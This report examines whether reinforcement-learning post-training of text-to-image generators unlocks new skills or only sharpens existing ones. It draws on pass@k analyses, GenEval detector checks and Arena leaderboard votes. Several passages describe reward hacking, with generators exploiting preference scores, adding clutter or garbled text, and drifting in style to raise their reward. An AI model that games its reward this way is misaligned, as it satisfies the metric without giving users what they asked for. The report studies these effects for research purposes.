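pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. If one image in four is correct, pass@1 is 25% and pass@2 is 50%, because three of the six possible pairs include the correct image. The benchmark score is the average over prompts.

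*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes sharpening, where a generator succeeds more often on prompts it could already solve, from unlocking, where it starts solving new ones. A generator that succeeds 20% of the time on every prompt has an 83% chance of at least one success in eight attempts (pass@8), and its pass@32 is over 99%. Training could therefore raise its pass@1 to 83% through sharpening alone. If a generator instead always succeeds on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest, its pass@k is 20% for every k, and the score can rise only through unlocking.

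### The gain, skill by skill

Zhang and Liu tested the public Flow-GRPO model on GenEval's 553 official prompts, none of which was in its training data. The trained and untrained generators each made 32 images per prompt from the same 32 random starts. They counted an image as correct only if it had exactly the requested number of each object, whereas GenEval's official rule usually accepts extra ones. Under this stricter rule, the average score rose from 0.51 before training to 0.91 after. Under the official rule, the same images score 0.64 and 0.94, close to the published figures.

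The last column of the table shows how many attempts the untrained generator needs to match a single attempt by the trained one.

| Skill | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@32 before | pass@32 after | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 5 |
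| Attribute binding | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 8 |
| Spatial relations | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 1.00 | more than 128 |

On the first four skills, the generator became more consistent but gained little new ability, since pass@32 barely changed. Pass@32 had little room to rise, because the untrained generator could already solve 347 of these 353 prompts within 32 attempts. On attribute binding, the generator gained some consistency and some new ability. Over the whole benchmark, one sample from the trained generator does as well as 31 from the untrained one, but this ratio does not hold for any of the six skills individually.

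For spatial relations, however, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", the untrained generator never succeeded on 31 of the 100 prompts, so its pass@32 was 69%. If it had succeeded 16% of the time on every prompt, its pass@32 would have been over 99%. After training, it succeeded on those 31 prompts 93% of the time.

When Zhang and Liu drew 128 images per prompt, the untrained generator solved at least once 20 of the 31 prompts it had failed in 32 attempts. Unlocking therefore includes making very rare successes common. Even so, the untrained generator's pass@128 was 0.89, below the trained generator's pass@1.

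Grouping prompts by how often the untrained generator had solved them gives better evidence that it learned something new. The starting rate hardly mattered for spatial relations, where prompts it had never solved reached a 93% success rate after training and those it had solved 9 to 16 times out of 32 reached 95%. For the other five skills, the figures were 31% and 93%.

The untrained generator's main difficulty with the 31 prompts was layout. For "a dog right of a tie", it usually drew a dog wearing a tie. Across 128 images per prompt, it drew both objects in 28% of images, but arranged them as requested in only 5% of those. After training, it arranged them correctly in 98% of the images that contained both.

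### How much could selection have achieved?

If training only made the generator more consistent, best-of-n selection from the untrained generator's images should recover much of the gain. Zhang and Liu calculated how much of Flow-GRPO's gain the untrained generator would recover if GenEval's detector chose the best of its images. Choosing from eight images would recover 41% of the gain on spatial relations and 90% on the other five skills. Choosing from 32 would recover only 63% on spatial relations.

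Relations account for 35% of the total gain. For the other 65%, training mainly saves computation, because a user gets from one image what would otherwise require generating several and checking each with a detector.

### Why one training run could do both

Zhang and Liu attribute the difference to how training on one prompt affects results for that prompt and others. GRPO compares images generated for the same prompt, so it can reinforce only differences that appear among them. If the generator gets a relation right 2% of the time, 62% of groups of 24 images will have no image that gets it right. Flow-GRPO's reward gives partial credit for drawing both objects, so training on such a group can still teach the generator to include them, but not where to put them.

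The generator also cannot explore more widely when every attempt fails, because the developer fixes the amount of noise in each step.

But all prompts share the same network. Let g be the change in the weights from training on one prompt, and g′ the direction that would make a particular image more likely for another prompt. For a small update, the log probability of that image changes by roughly

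step size × (g · g′).

If g is (2, 1) and g′ is (1, 1), their dot product is 3, so training on the first prompt also helps with the second. If g′ is (−1, 2), the dot product is zero, and training on the first prompt has no effect on the second. When the generator ignores the word "left" in many prompts, training on successes from some of them can correct the fault in all of them, provided there are enough successes and enough prompts with that fault. Spatial relations made up 41% of the prompts sampled in Flow-GRPO's training.

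A fault tied to one word should be harder to correct this way. For "a purple bear", the generator drew a purple toy both before and after training, which the detector classed as a teddy bear and marked wrong. A version trained without a KL penalty drew a purple animal and passed every time, but its images all had the same pale background. Its success rate also fell more than 10 points below the untrained generator's on ten prompts, while the version trained with the penalty fell that far on one.

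### Objects left out of training

To see which kind of gain comes first, Zhang and Liu trained their own model on relation prompts that used 60 of GenEval's 80 object types. They then tested it on prompts in which both objects came from those 60 and on prompts in which both came from the other 20. The table gives success rates, with separate columns for prompts that the untrained generator failed in all 32 attempts.

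| Training images | Practised objects, all prompts | Practised objects, never solved before | New objects, all prompts | New objects, never solved before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| 26,000 | 24% | 3% | 25% | 4% |
| 44,000 | 30% | 14% | 25% | 6% |
| 78,000 | 53% | 45% | 40% | 14% |
| 95,000 | 54% | 41% | 42% | 13% |

Sharpening came first and helped both groups about equally. Unlocking came later and mostly for practised objects, so at this stage the model had not learned a general rule for "left of". Nine prompts with practised objects never appeared in training but reached the same 53% as those that did, so the model had not just memorised prompts either.

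These results come from a single training run, with only 13 and 17 prompts in the never-solved groups. Performance on new objects might catch up with longer training. The gain Liu and colleagues found on unseen classes does not resolve this, because it is an average over all the GenEval skills, most of which can improve by sharpening alone.

### Text and variety

Flow-GRPO's text-rendering model became more consistent and also learned new skills. On 200 new prompts, the share of images with exactly the right text rose from 19% to 64%, a rate the untrained generator could match if given 12 attempts per prompt. But the share of prompts with at least one correct image in 32 attempts (pass@32) also rose, from 79% to 97%, and it rose most for text of 17 or more characters. Of the 42 phrases that the untrained generator never wrote correctly in 32 attempts, the trained one wrote 37 correctly at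 least once. Its average success rate on the 42 was only 35%, so it remained unreliable on many of them.

Training made the generator more reliable but reduced the variety of its images. Zhang and Liu measured how much eight images for the same prompt differed, using features from the vision network DINOv2. The average distance between images fell from 0.36 to 0.24 after training. The drop in failures explains little of this, since the distance among correct images alone fell from 0.34 to 0.24. For prompts about spatial relations, the trained generator often drew two separate objects on a plain background in nearly the same composition. Training methods that reward variety might reduce this effect, but the study did not test them.

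The study covers one base model and one algorithm, so the split between new skills and greater consistency may differ in other generators. The explanation is less certain than the measurements, because Zhang and Liu tested its predictions but did not measure whether updates from different prompts point in similar directions. The reason only relations were fully unlocked can't be determined from the public model, because relations had both the most room for improvement and the most training prompts.

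### The same dispute over language models

The question first arose for language models trained with verifiable rewards. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

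A model can reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked. In a test on only two problems, they also found that base models assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions. Distillation, in which a model is trained to imitate a stronger one's reasoning, did raise pass@k at every k they tested.

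According to Zhang and Liu, *ProRL* (2025) found the opposite after longer reinforcement learning. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models, including the later ProRL v2, with their starting models on mathematics and physics. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to the net gain on any test set. Most of the improvement came from answering more reliably or finishing within the length limit. For ProRL v2 on physics, at the length limit used in its training, finishing within the limit accounted for the whole gain. All 20 starting models had already learned to reason at length, which may have left fewer new skills for the training to bring out.

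Reinforcement learning has clearly extended what a model can do in at least one other task. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model learned to write formal specifications for programs. With 256 attempts at each of 300 problems, it solved 96.3%, compared with 85.7% for its starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved.

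The most likely explanation for these conflicting results is that training needs some successes to build on. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that GRPO tends to lose the ability to solve problems whose correct answers are too rare to appear reliably in its groups of sampled answers. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. Pass@256 rose 9.8 points over the base models when the training problems were chosen by difficulty and a teacher supplied a few worked solutions for problems at the edge of the model's ability.

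The closest parallel to the image results comes from Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models on a puzzle game with nine rules, each involving a familiar tool that sometimes stops working, so that the player should switch to another. When switching was rare at the start, 138 of 210 training runs learned it for none of the rules, 53 learned it for all nine, and the other 19 learned it for some. In one run, the model never tried switching on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

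Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would succeed from the expected number of groups containing a successful switch. A run had even odds of success when that number was about 35. Their models had at most 85 million parameters and the game was artificial, but the results show that a model can learn a skill from its successes on some problems and use it on others. Difficult mathematics problems may share fewer such skills than prompts about left and right, which would help explain why pass@k rises in some studies and not in others.

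### Does GenEval still agree with people?

The image results depend on GenEval's detector, which also supplied Flow-GRPO's training reward. *GenEval* (2023) found that the benchmark's results matched human annotators' judgments 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. But the detector was trained on ordinary photographs, and image generators have changed a great deal since 2023, so the 83% figure may not hold for newer models.

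In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human judgments of GenEval images from eight generators, with three people judging each image. The table compares the detector's scores with people's scores for six of the generators.

| Generator | Detector | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
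| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The detector roughly matched human ratings for the two oldest generators but scored Gemini 17.7 points lower than people did. It also put Qwen-Image 6 points ahead of Gemini, although people rated them almost equally. When the generators received more detailed versions of the prompts, people scored the best one at 96.7%, so GenEval has little room left to distinguish strong generators.

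This makes the Flow-GRPO result harder to interpret, because training can raise the score by making correct images easier for the detector to recognise. For example, Kamath and colleagues point out that the detector would probably reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the two objects overlap too much. The model trained with Flow-GRPO avoids this problem because it tends to draw objects well apart.

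The detector's errors are unlikely to explain most of the gain on spatial relations. The untrained generator did worst on "left of" and "right of", where it chose the correct side in 21% of the images that contained both objects. Hidden or overlapping objects should cause fewer detector errors on these relations than on "above" and "below". But Kamath and colleagues did not test a Flow-GRPO model, and Zhang and Liu did not use human judges, so it is unknown how large a gain people would see.

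GenEval 2, the proposed replacement, has 800 harder prompts, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". Human raters judged that the best generator got every detail right on only 35.8% of the prompts tested. The automatic score uses a vision-language model to answer a question about each detail, then takes the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the correct answers. One missing detail lowers this score more than it would lower an ordinary average. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43 instead of 0.63.

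A large gain on GenEval 2 may make little difference to people using other prompts. *EPIC* (2026) describes a system that checks each requirement in a prompt and edits or redraws the image, with no further training. The system raised one generator's GenEval 2 score from 34% to 71%. On the more varied DrawBench prompts, however, people did not significantly prefer its images to the generator's ordinary output, either for quality or for match to the prompt.

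## Do outside users prefer the trained image models?

The most direct evidence comes from blind votes by people who had no part in the training. Arena, the company behind the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, runs a similar leaderboard for image generators. A user types a prompt, sees images from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. In October 2026, Ban and colleagues at Arena reported that users preferred two generators with reward training to the same generators without it, one by a clear margin and the other only slightly.

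The two generators were FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter model from Black Forest Labs, and Ideogram 4, a 9.3-billion-parameter model from Ideogram AI. The team put most of its new work into the reward and trained both generators with DiffusionNFT, which learns from finished images and their scores.

### Votes, checklists and detectors

One part of the reward is a preference model. The team built it by adding a scoring layer to Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model, and training it on about 5 million Arena votes from April 2025 to June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. In parallel experiments, they instead used PickScore, a public preference model.

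Votes reflect an image's overall look and reveal little about small omissions, so the second part checks whether the image contains what the prompt describes. It uses a method from *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), an earlier paper by much of the same team. A language model turned each of 10,000 training prompts into yes/no questions, 18 on average, and a vision-language model answers them for each image. The faithfulness reward is the share of "yes" answers. Some questions depend on others, so if a prompt describes tiny skulls and the image has no skulls, the question about their size also counts as a "no".

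This checklist can lead to clutter, because extra objects may make the requested ones easier to recognise. One prompt specified that toys appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on the preference and faithfulness rewards also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The third part, the constraint reward, therefore checks that the image contains nothing the user would not want.

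A prompt like "cat in red moccasins" leaves most of the picture to the generator, so penalising additions makes no sense. A language model sorted the prompts into strict, neutral and open, and the constraint reward applies only to the strict ones, about 31% of prompts. In a check on 400 prompts, two of the researchers agreed with the model 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict.

After a first round of training, the team examined 205 failures and found two recurring faults. The generator added unrequested, garbled text, and it drifted towards photorealism on prompts for illustrations. The team built a detector for each fault. The text detector uses a single image. The photorealism detector compares the image with one that the untrained generator made for the same prompt, and it runs only when a photographic look would be wrong.

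### How the scores combine

The three scores have different scales, so the program first normalises each one:

normalised score = (score − batch mean) / batch standard deviation.

The total reward is then

R = p + f + g · c,

where p, f and c are the normalised preference, faithfulness and constraint scores, and g is 1 for a strict prompt and 0 for any other. If a detector finds a fault, a positive p becomes zero, while a negative p stays as it is.

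Suppose a user writes a strict prompt for a simple drawing of a fox on a white background. Image A is the more attractive of two candidates, but it has a line of meaningless lettering under the fox.

| | Batch mean | Standard deviation | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.6, normalised to 1.5 | 2.1, normalised to 0.25 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.85, normalised to 0.5 | 0.80, normalised to 0 |
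| Constraint score | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60, normalised to −1.0 | 0.90, normalised to 0.5 |
| Total without the detector | | | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Total with the detector | | | −0.5 | 0.75 |

The detector reverses the order of the two images here, but it doesn't always do so, because it cancels only the preference score. If the prompt were open, the constraint scores would drop out and A would still beat B, 0.5 to 0.25.

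The researchers gave images no bonus for passing a detector, because a bonus would be one more score for the generator to exploit.

DiffusionNFT compares each image's total with the average for the 24 images made from the same prompt. It then divides the difference by the spread of the whole batch, so tiny differences among similar images don't turn into large advantages. GRPO usually divides by the spread of the group instead.

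For FLUX.2-dev, the team trained one model without the detectors and another with them, then averaged their weights. For Ideogram 4, they used no detectors because they saw no clear reward hacking, but they added a reward for correct lettering because training had damaged the model's ability to write text in images.

### What the votes showed

The table gives Arena scores, with win rates calculated from the Elo formula.

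| Generator | Untrained | Trained | Gain | Expected win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1132.8 ± 14 | 1202 ± 13 | 69 | 60% |
| Ideogram 4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1224 ± 13 | 20 | 53% |

If the errors in the two scores are independent, FLUX.2-dev's gain is 69 ± 19 points, which means the trained model would win 57% to 62% of comparisons with the untrained one. That is a solid improvement. Ideogram 4's gain is 20 ± 14 points, or a win rate of 51% to 55%. This gain is probably real, but the untrained model would still win 47 of every 100 comparisons.

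On the leaderboard of 4 September 2026, a 69-point gain lifted FLUX.2-dev above FLUX.2-Max (1162), a model from the same company. The trained Ideogram 4 scored higher than every open model, but closed models such as Nano Banana 2 (1261) and Seedream 5.0 Pro (1258) scored well above it.

FLUX.2-dev had scored 1190 before the team averaged in the model trained with detectors. The 12 points it gained afterwards are within the margin of error, so the votes don't show whether the detectors and the averaging helped.

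### Which parts of the reward mattered

The team used AI judges to compare versions of the reward. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared images from the trained and untrained FLUX.2-dev for 1,000 Arena prompts, with each pair shown in both orders, and GPT-5.4 then judged the same images. The table gives the trained model's win rate when the reward used the preference model built from Arena votes. Gemini's figures have a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

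| Reward | Gemini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| The same, with constraints on every prompt | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| The same, with constraints on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| All three, with detectors that cancel preference reward | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| All three, with a bonus for passing the detectors | 52.6% | 47.3% |
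| Average of the models trained with and without detectors | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Combining preference and faithfulness worked far better than using either alone. Restricting constraints to strict prompts probably helps too, but this is less certain. It added almost 4 points with Gemini as the judge and less than 1 with GPT-5.4. With PickScore as the preference model, it added 6 and 11 points, respectively.

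Adding the detectors changed which prompts the model failed on but did not raise the overall win rate. The model trained without them clearly lost to the untrained generator on 204 prompts, and the model trained with them clearly lost on 234, but only 92 prompts were on both lists. This may be why the average of the two models did better than either. Adding a reward bonus for passing the detectors removed most of the gain from training, which supports the researchers' decision to use them only as vetoes.

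Training the preference model on more votes also raised the generator's win rate. The rate was 53.7% with about 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set.

Optimising the preference score alone gave a barely measurable gain at best, and it didn't last. With the Arena preference model as the only reward, FLUX.2-dev's win rate peaked at 50.7% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. With PickScore, the win rate was already below 50% at the first check. In both runs, the images matched their prompts less and less well. With a single overall score, a more attractive image can make up for missing content, and attractiveness seems easier to improve. Ideogram 4 did worse, with a best win rate of 26.6% when the Arena model was the reward.

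These win rates are somewhat inflated, because the team saved five versions of each model and reported the one that did best on the same 1,000 prompts. They also tested the chosen versions on 791 prompts from outside Arena, where adding constraints to preference and faithfulness raised the win rate only from 55.6% to 56.3%, while the averaged model reached 60.1%. Ban and colleagues suggest that the outside prompts were simpler and left less for the checklists to correct. They ran each experiment with a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

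The results are also uncertain because judges can disagree about whether training helped. After the team trained Ideogram 4 on preference, faithfulness and lettering, its win rate against the version before this training was 40% with Gemini as the judge and 58% with GPT-5.4.

### Testing on the voters who supplied the training data

All six researchers list Arena as an affiliation, so the company that runs the leaderboard also trained the models and reported their success. Blind voting prevents users from favouring the company's entries, but the test still isn't independent of the training, because Arena users cast the votes used to train the preference model, supplied the training prompts and judged the results. The experiment shows that a generator can be trained to make images this group prefers. Another group, such as professional illustrators, might see a smaller gain or none.

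There is some evidence from language models that training and testing on data from the same source affects results. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, fine-tuned a language model on mixtures containing different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment does not show a gain in live votes. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but it doesn't remove the concern about using the same source for training and testing.

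Singh and colleagues also criticised the way companies could test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models. If a company tests many versions and publishes only the best score, that score will be too high on average, because it was probably raised partly by luck. They also found that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third.

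*The Leaderboard Illusion* and LMArena disagree about how much private testing can inflate a score. The paper's simulations put the inflation at about 100 points for 10 versions and about 50 points for 20, which are hard to reconcile. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It also said that any developer could test private versions under a policy it had published in March 2024. It promised to mark some scores as provisional until they had 2,000 fresh votes.

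A rough calculation supports the lower estimate when the versions are equally good. If each score has a 95% margin of ±13, as the trained FLUX.2-dev's appears to, the highest score among ten equally good versions would be about 10 points too high on average. An error of that size could not explain FLUX.2-dev's 69-point gain, but it would be half of Ideogram 4's. Ban and colleagues report Arena scores for two trained versions of FLUX.2-dev and one of Ideogram 4.

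Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model to Arena twice. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between those results. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. Both are right, so a difference of a few places on the leaderboard means little. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena was defending its own product and many of its critics worked at Cohere, whose models compete there.

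Image rankings also depend on what users ask for. Arena analysed more than 4 million image prompts and found that about 43% were for photorealistic or cinematic pictures, while about 10% involved 3D modelling. In January 2026, FLUX.2-dev did well on commercial design, art and lettering but poorly on portraits, so a different mix of prompts would have changed its overall score. Arena also removed about 15% of prompts as unsuitable, such as requests for a written résumé. Removing them raised strong models' scores and lowered weak models' scores. A before-and-after comparison is therefore reliable only if the votes behind both scores were filtered in the same way.

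### What makers of image models disclose

Ban and colleagues started from models that were already on the market, so their gains don't include the effect of any preference training that Black Forest Labs and Ideogram AI had already done. Outsiders can learn how much reward training contributes to a commercial model only if its maker publishes a comparison, and few makers do.

Xu and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team entered their image model in public arenas both with its final training (Qwen-Image-2.0-RL) and without it (the base model). The final training raised the model's score from 1115 to 1193 for generating images and from 1256 to 1349 for editing them. Those gains of 78 and 93 points correspond to expected win rates of 61% and 63% over the base model. The image-generation score rose in every category of prompt, most in 3D modelling (93 points) and photorealism (91 points).

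The reward came from several vision-language models. For image generation, one scored how well the image matched the prompt, another how the image looked, and a third the faces, skin and hair in portraits. Each model assigned a probability to every score from 1 to 5, and its reward was the average of those scores, weighted by probability. For example, a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5 would give 4.4. The weights on the three rewards depended on the type of prompt, and the portrait reward counted more for portraits.

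Unlike most developers of reward models, Xu and colleagues had people rate single images instead of choosing between two. They report that a reward model they trained on pairs led to worse textures and more visible flaws. Their evidence is a set of example images, and Ban and colleagues got good results from pairwise votes, so it remains unclear whether rating single images works better.

The 78 points in the arena reflect the combined effect of reinforcement learning and a second training stage. Xu and colleagues first used a method based on GRPO to train one model to generate images and another to edit them. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate both. They say this second stage gave better pictures than training one model on all the rewards at once, but again they show only examples.

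On Qwen-Image-Bench, the team's own benchmark, the overall score rose from 55.2 to 57.8, and the score for creative generation rose from 58.2 to 64.9. GPT Image 2 had the highest overall score, 64.7. Arena votes and benchmark points are on different scales, so the small overall gain on the benchmark doesn't contradict the larger gain in the arena.

The earlier *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), on the same model family, compared the base and trained models using sample pictures. The table lists these disclosures alongside those for two other widely used models.

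| Model | Reward training | Reward | Published comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.0-RL | a method based on GRPO, then imitation of the trained models | vision-language models for prompt match, aesthetics and portraits, plus separate rewards for editing | arena score before and after, up 78 points |
| Seedream 4.0 | RLHF, algorithm not stated | not stated | finished model against rivals |
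| HunyuanImage 3.0 | DPO, MixGRPO, SRPO and an in-house method | the company's own reward models | finished model against rivals |

ByteDance's report, *Seedream 4.0* (2025), says that every stage of the final training improved the model, but it gives no figure for the RLHF stage. In September 2025 the finished model ranked first on an Artificial Analysis leaderboard, with 1220 points to Seedream 3.0's 1156. ByteDance had also changed the architecture, the training data and much else between the two versions, so outsiders can't isolate the gain from reward training.

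Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes its methods in more detail but has the same problem. Tencent used DPO to reduce distortions, MixGRPO to improve prompt match and appearance, and SRPO, which trains early denoising steps, to add realism. More than 100 professional evaluators compared the finished model with others on 1,000 prompts. Its "relative win rate", which usually means wins minus losses, was 14.1% over HunyuanImage 2.1 and 1.2% over Seedream 4.0. The first figure reflects every change between the two Hunyuan models, and the second is close to a tie.

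Training methods now vary across other reports. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes using DPO for most of the preference training, because it needs less computation, and GRPO for a smaller round of refinement. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) describes a reward model built from preference pairs labelled with a simple rule instead of by people paid to compare images. *Lens* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with written rubrics, which Ban and colleagues also use for part of their reward.

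The closest thing to a before-and-after test of Seedream is the *RewardDance* experiment by Wu and colleagues at ByteDance, but it measured only how well images matched their prompts and did not involve outside users.
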